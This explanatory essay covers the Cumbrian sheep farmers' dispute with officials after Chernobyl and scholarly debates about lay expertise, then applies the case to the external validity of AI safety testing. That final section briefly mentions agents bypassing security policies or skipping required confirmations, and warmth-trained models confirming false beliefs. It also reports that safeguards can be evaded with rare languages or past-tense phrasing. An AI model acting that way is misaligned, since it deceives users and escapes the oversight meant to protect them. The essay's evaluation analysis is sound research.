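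Nisbet confirms that there were no older results from the fells. Scientists had studied sheep near Sellafield, but *137Cs uptake by sheep grazing tidally-inundated and inland pastures* describes work on a saltmarsh in 1982 and on pastures beside the plant in 1984. The saltmarsh vegetation generally had about a hundred times as much caesium-137 as the inland vegetation, because the tide left contaminated silt on it. Researchers had apparently looked where they expected to find Sellafield's caesium. The farmers thought the ministry either was hiding results or had been negligent, and negligence fits the evidence better. But without older results, the ministry had no measurements to support its claim that the fells had been clean.

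### The isotope test

Scientists relied instead on the ratio of the two isotopes. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its activity and caesium-134 about two. (Wynne mistakenly gives less than a year for caesium-134.) As a deposit ages, the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. Chernobyl fallout was fresh and had a ratio of about 2:1. Sellafield usually stored its fuel for several years before reprocessing it, so its discharges had a ratio of about 10:1. By 1986 the caesium-134 from the 1957 fire had halved 14 times and was practically gone, and very little was left from the bomb tests of the 1950s and early 1960s.

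For the first year or more, officials told public meetings that the ratio cleared Sellafield. Irwin and Wynne (1996), in *Misunderstood misunderstandings*, give their claim as being that caesium from Chernobyl was "clearly distinguishable" from Sellafield's. With unmixed samples it is. But soil on the fells holds caesium from several sources at once. Let *f* be the share of the caesium-137 that came from Chernobyl, and suppose the rest is so old that it has no caesium-134 left. Then

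*ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 = 2 / f*

If all the caesium-137 came from Chernobyl, the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 is 2:1. If half did, and the rest came from sources with almost no caesium-134 left, the ratio is 4:1. Scientists can therefore estimate Chernobyl's share from the ratio only by making an assumption about the other sources. If the rest were recent Sellafield caesium at 10:1, a reading of 4:1 would mean that only 37.5% came from Chernobyl. The ratio also cannot separate the 1957 fire from the bomb tests, because almost no caesium-134 is left from either. The test was very good at detecting Chernobyl caesium but much worse at showing what else was there and who had released it.

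Wynne reports that officials later admitted that only about half of the radiocaesium came from Chernobyl, and attributed the rest to "other sources", including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Measurements in *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium* (Beresford, Howard and colleagues, 1992) support this. At two sites in the restricted part of Cumbria, sampled at the end of 1989, older caesium made up 59% and 44% of the caesium-137.

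So the farmers who said that the caesium "was here before" were right about much of it, and the officials had been far too definite. One farmer believed there had been low-level fallout ever since Sellafield opened and that "Chernobyl has gone on top of it". That is nearly right, but it leaves out fallout from the bomb tests.

The weapons tests left caesium in places where nobody would suspect Sellafield. Chaplow and colleagues report that across the Pennines in North Yorkshire, a significant share of the caesium-137 in some samples also came from sources other than Chernobyl, mostly weapons tests. In Cumbria, most of the older caesium had been in the ground for more than 20 years, according to Beresford and colleagues, so it can't have come from recent discharges.

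Chernobyl also probably accounted for a larger share of the caesium in the sheep than in the soil. The older caesium had sunk deeper, where plants took up less of it, and at first plants took up fresh Chernobyl caesium more readily. The 1,000 Bq/kg limit applies to caesium-134 and caesium-137 combined. If half of the caesium-137 in the soil in 1986 came from Chernobyl, then so did about 60% of the total radiocaesium, because nearly all the caesium-134 came from there.

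Chernobyl was almost certainly the main source of the caesium in the sheep in 1986, although some short accounts of the case wrongly state that it was Sellafield. The 1957 fire also added some caesium, but the isotope ratio can't show how much.

### The forecast of years

Waldman's abstract repeats another common mistake, that the farmers forecast "years, if not a decade" of contamination. Wynne's 1992 paper contains no such forecast, and neither does the account of Cumbria in "May the Sheep Safely Graze?". Some farmers came to believe that the scientists had known all along that the high levels would last. But they made that accusation after the scientists' forecast had failed, and it doesn't mean that the farmers themselves had known.

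The farmers' actions in 1986 also count against the story. Many took the official advice, held on to their lambs and lost money as a result. They would hardly have waited a few more weeks for the contamination to clear if they had expected it to last ten years. Nisbet quotes a Welsh farmer who told the BBC that "we were told, and presumed" it would be over in weeks or months.

Ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had foreseen the problem and told the government at the time, but that its advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. The ecologists too were speaking with hindsight, though published research on organic soils makes their claim plausible. The popular version of the story credits the farmers with knowledge of soil chemistry that ecologists had.

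### Why the farmers kept their doubts private

Farmers rarely mentioned Sellafield in public, and Wynne says they refused to admit their suspicions to the media. The plant was by far the biggest employer in the area, with about 5,000 regular workers, and many farmers had relatives and neighbours who worked there. Those families needed to believe it was well run. The farmers also had lambs to sell, and a story about thirty years of contamination from Sellafield would have hurt sales more than one about an accident in Ukraine.

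They also depended on the official experts, who tested the sheep and advised on when the restrictions could end. One farmer compared this to not arguing with a doctor who "jabs you up the backside to cure your headache". Another said "you can think your own ideas".

Taking this silence for agreement would have been a mistake. Farmers had not been openly hostile over the milk in 1957, and they mostly kept out of a public inquiry into Sellafield's expansion in 1977, so their criticism after 1986 looked sudden. Wynne thinks they had had doubts for years. This is hard to prove from interviews done in the late 1980s, because people who are angry now may remember having been suspicious all along. But a study by a researcher named Jupp, which Wynne describes, makes the idea more believable. People living near hazardous chemical plants in Britain named the company as the first place they would go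 for information, but ranked it last for trust. They would go to the company because they thought informing the public was its job.

The farmers were most reliable on questions where they could learn from their mistakes at work. Anyone who misjudged the valley grass found out by winter and could do better the next year. But they couldn't tell from their work whether the caesium on the fell came from Chernobyl, Sellafield or bomb tests. They relied instead on how close Sellafield was and how the nuclear industry had treated them before. That gave them good reason to doubt the official answer, but it wasn't enough to establish where the caesium came from.

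## What did Wynne conclude, and how do his critics read the case?

Wynne thought it reasonable that the farmers judged the scientists as well as their claims, and few of his critics deny it. His critics have argued with him for more than twenty years about what follows from this, especially whether the farmers were members of the public or a second, unrecognised group of experts.

### Trust and identity

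A farmer who heard in June 1986 that the ban would last three weeks also knew who was saying so, remembered what they had said in May, and knew that he would bear the loss if they were wrong. Wynne calls this a "social package", because people take in the message and the relationship together. The farmer couldn't measure caesium himself, so he had to decide how far to rely on people who could, and their past conduct was some of the best evidence he had.

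By 1992 many researchers already accepted that trust mattered more than technical understanding. Wynne thought they were starting to treat trust as something fixed in a person's head that a survey could measure. In his view it depends on people's ties to one another and on how they see themselves. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, describes a farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield and also helped on the farm. Other farmers he knew, from further away, believed that the plant was partly to blame for the caesium. They said so to Wynne but were careful about saying it openly in the area. Agreeing with them would have undermined something the farmer's brother and neighbours depended on, but disagreeing would have set him against people whose opinion he valued. He knew he was torn and explained this quite clearly to Wynne, but a questionnaire could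 easily have recorded him as a "don't know".

Wynne uses the same idea to explain why farmers held two theories about the scientists that can't both be true. One was that the scientists had known all along that the caesium would last and had hidden it, and the other was that they hadn't known and were too arrogant to admit it. Wynne thinks looking for consistency here is futile, because the farmers were using both theories to defend their standing as specialists against people who seemed to threaten it. That may be right as psychology, but anyone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know which theory is true, since an institution that hides its results needs a different remedy from one that never did the research.

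The form of the official advice partly threatened the farmers' standing. Hill farmers were used to uncertainty and to changing their plans, and Wynne argues that the scientists' confident statements left no room for this adaptability. Averages over several valleys ignored the differences between farms. To claim compensation, farmers needed documents, dates and signatures, which they mostly worked without. They passed their own knowledge from one generation to the next by word of mouth and apprenticeship, so officials couldn't find it in documents and didn't recognise it as expertise.

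It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from this clash of styles and how much from the forecast being wrong. If the caesium had cleared in three weeks, the farmers might have forgiven the officials' confident tone. Wynne had no comparison case in which officials were equally confident and turned out to be right.

### Seven questions that lay people ask

Wynne summed up the case in a list of seven criteria that lay people use to judge scientific claims. He thinks using them is rational.

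| What people ask | Example from Cumbria |
|---|---|
| Does the knowledge work? | The predictions failed. |
| Do the scientists' claims take account of other knowledge? | Scientists tested sheep without considering where on the fell they grazed, which the farmers knew. |
| Does the scientists' practice take account of other knowledge? | Scientists set up field experiments that the farmers expected to fail. |
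| Is the form of the knowledge recognisable, as well as its content? | Official statements were more certain, and the figures more standardised, than anything in the farmers' experience. |
| Are the scientists open to criticism? | They admitted no mistakes and did not accept that anyone else had relevant expertise. |
| What institutions do the scientists belong to? | The farmers considered those institutions' interests and their record of openness. |
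| What other issues does this one spill over into? | Scientists saw no connection between Chernobyl and the 1957 fire at Windscale. Farmers saw institutions behaving in the same way both times. |

In February 1987, ministry officials refused to let an American television crew film a public meeting, which gave the farmers fresh evidence that officials were not being open. The crew was making a documentary about how five countries had responded to Chernobyl. As the crew left, its producer said that Poland, then a communist state, had treated them more openly than Britain, and the farmers often repeated this.

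Only the first question on the list tests a claim directly against the world. The questions about other knowledge are a good guide to where mistakes are likely, because people who ignore relevant information tend to get things wrong. The remaining questions help someone decide how much weight to give a statement they can't check, but not what to believe instead. Officials did badly on nearly all seven questions when they spoke about Sellafield, but they were almost certainly right that Chernobyl was the main source of the contamination.

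Wynne argues that scientific institutions should be as frank in public about the limits of their knowledge as the farmers were in private about theirs. They should also accept criticism from what he calls "socially extended peer groups". A scientist's peers are normally other specialists in the same field, who check the work before anyone relies on it. Wynne would add people from the place where the knowledge will be used, which in Cumbria meant hill farmers. They would also help decide what counts as good enough knowledge for the purpose. He says little about how to choose these people or what should happen when they and the scientists still disagree.

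### Collins and Evans: two groups of experts

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans took up the problem of whom to include. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept that technical decisions often need more people than the officially qualified scientists. They complain that their colleagues had never said where to stop. If officials should have listened to hill farmers about sheep, should they also have listened to shoppers in London? Collins and Evans call this the Problem of Extension. (The "waves" of their title are periods in the study of science. During the first, in the 1950s and 1960s, scholars mostly took scientists' authority for granted. During the second, they examined science as a social activity and found it hard to say what was special about it.)

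Collins and Evans argue that the sheep farmers' case doesn't justify giving everyone a say in technical decisions. They see the farmers as a small group of specialists whose knowledge was as esoteric as that of any group of scientists, though they had no certificates. In their view, the scientists failed to recognise the farmers as fellow experts. Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" because a lay person is by definition not an expert.

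By the same reasoning, Collins and Evans say, scientists have nothing special to offer outside their own specialism and should count as ordinary citizens there. They distinguish between people with relevant experience and people without it, whatever their qualifications. On their view, a distinguished physicist who had never studied upland soils would have counted as an ordinary citizen in the Cumbrian case in 1986.

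They use a thought experiment to separate expertise from the rights that people have because a decision affects them. In it, a group of London financiers buys the Cumbrian farms as a weekend retreat just before the Chernobyl explosion and keeps the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired much of the right to be heard as owners, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge of sheep. The financiers could have sent a solicitor to protect their interests or expressed their wishes in a vote, but nobody can exercise a farmer's skill through a representative.

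Collins and Evans took their main categories of expertise from their own working lives. A sociologist who studies physicists begins with no expertise in physics. After enough time with them, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, the ability to hold an interesting conversation with them about their work. Very few sociologists gain contributory expertise, the skill to add something to the physics. The hill farmers had contributory expertise in keeping sheep on the fells, but they could not discuss radiation science in the scientists' terms, and the scientists seemed reluctant to learn to discuss hill farming.

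Collins and Evans then propose three theses about how two such groups can combine what they know:

1. Only one of the groups needs interactional expertise in the other's field.
2. Only the group that has this expertise can take responsibility for combining the knowledge.
3. Someone with enough interactional expertise should represent the other group, to make sure that the combination is done with integrity.

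So the scientists needed to learn enough about hill farming to use what the farmers told them. The farmers did not need to learn radiochemistry, but they did need a go-between who could tell whether the scientists had understood. AIDS activists in San Francisco managed without one by learning the language of clinical trials, after which researchers let them into the discussion. This took a long time, and Collins and Evans want institutions to hear from such people earlier. They add that a go-between must not only understand both fields but also be able to translate between them, which is a separate skill, closer to a teacher's or a journalist's.

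Collins and Evans suggest a scientist from the environmental group Greenpeace, or somebody like Wynne, as a go-between for Cumbria. Greenpeace would have been an awkward choice. Two years before Chernobyl, it had accused Sellafield's operators of contaminating local beaches beyond the legal limit. Farmers who kept their own suspicions of the plant out of the newspapers might not have wanted a well-known opponent of it to speak for them. Collins and Evans also say elsewhere in the paper that go-betweens should act as translators, not campaigners.

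Collins and Evans also give the farmers too much credit when they count long experience of sheep exposed to radioactive waste as part of the farmers' expertise. Nobody can see or smell caesium, and nobody had measured it on the high fells before 1986, so decades beside Sellafield had taught the farmers nothing about how it gets from peat into a lamb. They had learned a good deal about how Sellafield's managers behaved. Collins and Evans have a better term for that knowledge, "discrimination", which means the ability to judge whom to believe without understanding the science.

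### When the public should have less say

Collins and Evans were uneasy that earlier studies "all push in the same direction", towards more public involvement. They therefore included two crashes from 1984 as cases where they think the public should have been less involved.

In July of that year the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran England's nuclear power stations, crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel, while some people watched at the site and many more on television. The flask survived, and the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said that anyone who wasn't convinced by this never would be. Other experts noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact, where a rail might have pierced the flask. The wagon carrying the flask also had no wheels, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

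In December, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 with 75 dummies on board to test a kerosene meant to make fires less likely after crashes that passengers could otherwise survive. The aircraft burned spectacularly, and the newspapers called the fuel a failure. The experts said that the crash was more violent than planned because a steel pylon had gone into an engine, that the fire was much less severe than it looked, and that some passengers could have escaped.

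Television viewers couldn't have worked any of this out from the pictures. Collins and Evans conclude that both tests needed a narrower group of judges, which should still have included experts from environmental and safety groups. They concede, though, that the public seems to have found Marshall unconvincing, which counts in Wynne's favour. The viewers knew nothing about the missing rails, but they could form a view of the man telling them what to think, and in this case that view served them well.

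Collins and Evans admit that they can identify experts within a field but have almost no way to decide which fields should count, beyond a rough test of whether the knowledge is continuous with existing science. They use this test to exclude astrology, and sheep farming passes it easily. In less obvious cases somebody has to decide which experience is relevant, and if that is the institution under criticism, it may well choose the fields it already knows. The ministry did roughly this in 1986 when it relied on lowland soil science.

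### Who chooses the question?

In June 2003 the journal *Social Studies of Science* published several responses to Collins and Evans. Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, argued that members of the public can legitimately have different concerns from experts, and that any citizen may take part in deciding what a public issue is about. Collins and Evans replied in the same issue with *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*.

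By 2008 Wynne was plainly tired of being misread. He denied ever saying that the public knows better than scientists. He wrote that his claim was that "publics know better than you think they do", and that they know some relevant things better than the experts. The evidence from Cumbria supports this limited claim. He also accepted, as too obvious to need saying, that scientists know more than other people about the technical questions they have trained to answer.

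Wynne objected that Collins and Evans ask who is best placed to answer a technical question, when someone has already decided that this is the question to ask. If officials treat nuclear power purely as a matter of risk, people who still object after hearing that the risk is small will seem not to have understood. Some of them may be objecting to who controls the technology, or to promises they don't believe. Wynne argues that this is how the deficit model keeps coming back, even in institutions that have officially given it up.

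Collins and Evans would send such objections to the political side of the decision, where every citizen has a say. Wynne replies that officials and scientists have often already made political choices within the technical work. He gave an example in *Strife of Brian*, an interview about the politics of science (Antonsen and Nilsen, 2013). The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on genetically modified crops, assessed their environmental risk as if the whole Union were one environment. Yet growing conditions in Finland differ from those in Greece, and Austria has many organic farms whose crops could be contaminated by pollen from modified ones. The authority also compared the new crops with ordinary intensive farming. A crop that looks harmless by that comparison may look needlessly damaging beside a gentler way of farming. More expertise in biology would help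 measure the damage accurately, but it wouldn't settle which comparison to make.

The valley pastures are a simpler example. Officials wanted to know how to get lambs below 1,000 Bq/kg, while farmers wanted to know how to sell this year's lambs and still have a healthy flock next year. A radiation scientist is the right person for the first problem and a hill farmer for the second, but ranking their expertise cannot settle how much of next year's flock is worth risking to bring this year's lambs under the limit.

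Wynne is right that the technical and the political are mixed, and his examples are hard to sort into Collins and Evans's two categories. But he doesn't explain how an open negotiation over what the issue means is supposed to end. Collins and Evans start from the fact that politicians usually have to decide before scientists agree. Once the government had readings above the limit from lambs on their way to market, it could not wait for everyone to agree.

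### Jasanoff on expert judgement

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and the law at Harvard, also responded to Collins and Evans in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). Her *Judgment Under Siege* (2005) sets out a view of expertise that fits badly with their division of labour. She argues that governments ask scientists for judgements on incomplete evidence, and rarely ask questions that lie within one discipline. Such judgements always combine technical considerations with values. An expert who gives one is acting on the public's behalf, a little like a delegate, and so should answer to the public as well as to other specialists.

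If Jasanoff is right, including people with the right experience isn't enough. She says three things need scrutiny: the knowledge, the individual experts, and the committees or agencies through which they give advice. In her account, American regulators worry mostly about the quality of the knowledge and argue continually over peer review. Germans take great care that a committee represents every recognised viewpoint, but the committee then has little further contact with the public. The British rely on individuals with a record of public service and trust them to see what the country needs. She blames this habit for part of the BSE disaster, in which a narrow group of well-meaning people misjudged a problem too complex for them.

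Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) add in *No Funeral Bells* that deciding which facts matter is itself a value judgement. The announcement of 20 June 1986 illustrates this. Officials could have learned from soil chemistry that three weeks was doubtful for the fells, but they would still have had to decide whether to reassure shoppers with a date at the risk of misleading farmers. Adding a hill farmer to the advisory committee would have improved the advice on grass without requiring anyone to explain to the other farmers how the government had weighed their interests against those of shoppers.

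### Were the farmers more self-critical than the scientists?

Wynne wrote in 1992 that the farmers were more willing than the scientists to reflect on the status of their own knowledge. Durant (2008), in *Accounting for expertise*, objects that scholars like Wynne have replaced one gap between experts and the public with another. On Durant's account, they no longer say that experts understand and the public doesn't, but they now treat the public as able to examine its own assumptions and experts as unable to.

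Wynne answered that he had never meant to divide people into two kinds by how self-critical they are. He said that people are less self-critical the more power they have. People affected by a decision have to think about their own position, while people inside a powerful institution can avoid doing so. He apologised for having put this point in a footnote. He also distinguished research science from science that a government uses as a source of authority. Researchers do challenge one another a good deal, because they belong to many competing specialisms and often move between them.

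The 1992 paper largely supports him. He had already suggested in it that scientists and lay people alike may become self-critical only when criticism makes them feel insecure. But his evidence for the difference in Cumbria is lopsided. He knew the farmers' doubts from long private interviews, but judged the scientists mostly by their public statements. His team also interviewed scientists and officials, yet the paper quotes the farmers at length and gives the scientists very little space. Wynne admits that the scientists may have had private doubts and says that they "successfully suppressed these", but the farmers often refused to repeat their own doubts in public too. A fair test would compare both groups in private or both in public.

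### One case, and how scholars choose cases

Wynne presented his paper as a source of general insights, but he drew the seven criteria from a single episode. The farmers were also an unusual public because they shared a trade, a place and a history of dealing with the institution they distrusted. Most people who hear official advice about a risk share none of these.

Even people who turn up to a public debate may be unlike those who stay at home. In *Discriminating Citizens*, Evans and Plows describe Britain's 2003 national debate on genetically modified crops. Most of those who came to its roughly 670 public meetings had chosen to take part and already cared about the subject. To hear from the silent majority, the organisers also recruited 77 people for ten discussion groups, and the recruits' views differed from the volunteers'. Evans and Plows say that the volunteers' bias matters for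 learning what the public thinks, but much less for hearing from everyone who might know something useful.

How scholars pick their cases is a further problem. Kerr, Cunningham-Burley and Tutton note in *Shifting Subject Positions* that sociologists have built up an impressive range of case studies that favour greater lay involvement, and they list Wynne's among them. Yearley similarly observed in *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* (2000) that researchers had repeatedly reported local people's knowledge to be more sensitive to local conditions than the experts'. He also noted that such conflicts had become favourite places to study discontent with experts.

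Scholars looking for a good story about experts and the public will naturally notice those in which the experts were embarrassed. Suppose that local critics are right in one dispute out of ten, and that researchers write up nine of every ten disputes in which the critics were right but only one in nine of the rest. Out of 100 disputes, the literature will contain 9 in which the critics were right and 10 in which they were wrong, so a reader would conclude that local critics are right nearly half the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but they show why case studies can't be used to work out how often outsiders are right.

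Yearley's own study was a more useful kind of test. He applied Wynne's scheme, and a rival one by Funtowicz and Ravetz, to a different case, local people's understanding of an air quality model. Such a study can show whether people elsewhere judge experts in the way Wynne describes. Testing whether people who judge that way reach the right answer also requires cases in which they were wrong.

### The MMR vaccine

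The British scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is such a case. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in the *Lancet* about 12 children that suggested a possible link between the vaccine and autism. Many parents refused the vaccine, and measles returned. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

Wynne's criteria explain the parents' distrust rather well. Two years before Wakefield's paper, ministers admitted that BSE had probably infected people, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. Health officials spoke confidently about averages across millions of children to parents who were each thinking about one child. Some parents said their child had changed soon after the injection and that doctors wouldn't listen. A parent who went through the seven questions could easily have reached the wrong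 conclusion about the vaccine by deciding not to believe the government.

Parents do know their own children better than any official does. But children have their first MMR injection at about the age when the signs of autism often become noticeable, so the signs will sometimes appear soon after the injection by chance. A parent can't tell chance from cause by watching one child, because that takes a comparison between many vaccinated and unvaccinated children. The Cumbrian farmers had a similar difficulty with Sellafield, though they relied on closeness in space rather than time.

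Evans and Plows give the belief that MMR is dangerous as an example of a conclusion people can reach from their opinion of the organisations involved, without much grasp of the science. A much harsher essay posted by AidsTruth attacks social scientists who defend parents' right to refuse vaccines on the grounds that nobody can prove vaccines are completely safe. It also describes how, under President Thabo Mbeki, South Africa denied anti-retroviral drugs to pregnant women with HIV, and how some people welcomed this as a blow against Western imperialism.

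None of this refutes Wynne, who never said that distrustful people are right about the facts. Some of what parents wanted also fits his account of disputed questions. Many asked for three separate vaccines, and the government refused. Scientists could say how long separate injections would leave a child unprotected, but parents had as much right as anyone to speak on whether to allow that choice, and at what risk to other people's children. The MMR case does, however, refute the popular lesson of the sheep farmers' case, that we should expect local experience to be right when it conflicts with official science.

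### What each reading tells an institution to do

Suppose that a ministry has advised farmers to keep their lambs on the valley grass, and the farmers say that it can't be done.

Collins and Evans would have the ministry find out which of its critics have practical experience of the matter in dispute. Hill farmers do, unlike a worried shopper or a physicist from another field. The ministry would then send someone who can talk to both farmers and scientists, and change its advice if the farmers are right about the grass. In a later chapter, Collins and Evans say their approach works against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. So the ministry would be equally free to reject the farmers' view of where the caesium came from, since sheep farming gives nobody special knowledge of that.

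Wynne would have the ministry ask the farmers what they think the problem is before it defends its answer. It should also admit that its first forecast failed and say how unsure it is of the next one. If the farmers bring up a fire from thirty years ago, officials should treat it as relevant, because the farmers are explaining why they don't believe the ministry.

Jasanoff would want officials to explain in public how they had weighed the farmers' losses against the risk to people who eat lamb. She would not consider a review by other radiation scientists enough. Durant's criticism is a reason for anyone who takes the farmers' side to examine the farmers' assumptions as hard as the ministry's.

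These instructions are mostly compatible, but they conflict when a critic has no relevant experience but asks a good question, such as why the ministry has no measurements from the fells before 1986. Collins and Evans's approach gives the ministry no technical reason to listen to that person, while Wynne's and Jasanoff's would require the ministry to answer.

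## Can an AI safety assessment fail in the same way?

The ministry's 1986 forecast failed because it applied results from clay farmland to sheep grazing on peat. This was a failure of external validity, and AI developers can make the same kind of mistake. After a developer tests a model, customers may use it with prompts, languages and software that the tests didn't cover, and in longer sessions that last whole afternoons.

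### From the test to the user

Researchers who run trials of AI tools have started to plan for this problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks them to define which users, tasks and settings a finding is meant to cover. If they test one version of a model on a narrow task, with people who already know AI tools well, the result may not hold for beginners or the next version.

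It is hard even to define the real use that a chatbot's tests should represent. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what a user types next may depend on the model's last answer, the interface design and the user's task. A developer can assign a probability to every possible prompt, but the prompts future users type may not match those probabilities. So anyone who claims that a model fails once in a thousand uses is also making an assumption about what those uses will be, and should defend it.

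The assumption can fail, for example, when the language changes. Developers add safety training after a model's initial training, and it may not carry over to every kind of input. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that governments initiated and more than 100 experts guided, that people can sometimes get round a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data. Researchers have also got round safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. This is quite close to the clay and peat error. A developer that tested its safeguards only in English could measure them accurately and still be wrong about how well they work in another language, and the test results would show no sign of the problem.

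The software around a model also matters. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a job in many steps, other software controls which tools it can use and how much text it can process before it has to stop. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists a limit on text among the settings that can undermine external validity (whether results hold outside the test). It also warns that an agent may do well on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) while bypassing a security policy or failing to ask the user for a required confirmation. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better inside the company's own chat product, where safety instructions made the difference. A business that connects the same model to its own software may leave those instructions out.

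### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model fails none of them. If the tests are independent and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003*

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still be failing in 0.3% of uses, or 3,000 times in every million. If the true rate were higher, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean tests is roughly 3/*n*.

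| Clean tests | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Developers can easily overcount their tests. A developer that runs 100 prompts ten times each has 1,000 results. But if the model nearly always responds to the same prompt in the same way, the developer has learned little more than it would from 100 tests, and the bound is nearer 3%.

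Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test that finds no failures should change our beliefs about a model. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers at either a given rate or half that rate, and that a developer tries 520 prompts, the number in the public test set AdvBench, without getting a harmful answer. If the higher rate is 1%, this result divides the odds in its favour by about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the result reduces them by less than a quarter. Safety benchmarks provide good evidence about common failures, so Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless, but they provide very little evidence about rare ones. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer can't halve the odds.

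All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If they aren't, the bound fails altogether. Suppose that the tests represent 90% of real use, and that the other 10% consists of long sessions in languages that nobody tested. After 1,000 clean tests, the developer can put a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate in the part it tested. It can put no limit on the rate in the other part, which might be anything up to 100%. The bound on the overall rate is then

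*0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.3%*

That is about 103,000 failures per million uses instead of 3,000, and with a million clean tests it would still be 100,000. Few models will fail that often in the untested part, but a much lower rate can still make the developer's estimate far too low. A model that fails in 2% of the untested sessions and never anywhere else fails 2,000 times in a million uses, while a developer with a million clean tests would tell people to expect three at most. Similarly, no amount of extra grass from clay farmland would have improved the ministry's forecast for the fells.

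### The Epic sepsis model

American hospitals had a well-documented failure of this kind before chatbots became common. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients do better if doctors treat sepsis early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers usually judge such a model by how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. Epic reported 76 to 83%. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test on close to 40,000 stays in their own hospital, and got 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only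 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Epic disputed the study.

The two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from hospital bills and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, when a warning is of little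 use.

Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it didn't measure what a hospital needed to know. Similarly, the ministry had the right figure for how fast a lamb loses caesium but needed one for the grass.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found a similarly poor figure to Michigan's, 65%. But results varied widely from place to place, so Michigan's figure was not a safe guide for other hospitals either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83%.

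In 2022, Epic released a revised model that addressed the earlier criticisms of its method and let each hospital adjust it using records of its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The revised model scored between 82 and 92%, and this time the results supported Epic's own figures of 83 to 86%. The original model scored 65 to 84% at the same health systems.

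| Revised model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, one result per visit | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Ranking accuracy, every score counted separately | 72% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and its accuracy at Emory falls from 90% to 76% if researchers count every score instead of one result per visit. Alert thresholds differ so much between health systems that a setting copied from Emory would miss many cases in Michigan. All four health systems had already adjusted the model to their own patients, so Wong and colleagues couldn't judge how well it works without that adjustment. They advise every hospital to run its own test.

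The correction spread slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

### Language models in tests and in use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI and write that tests before release "often fail to predict real-world behaviour". In one experiment they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same as the others on standard benchmarks. A developer that made a model warmer to please its users and tested it only on those benchmarks would have missed the increase in errors.

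Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with good benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because even an excellent model would make some mistakes in that many interactions, and one needs to know how often such answers occurred.

An OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), examined whether tests could predict how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. It analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and compared the predicted rates directly with the observed ones.

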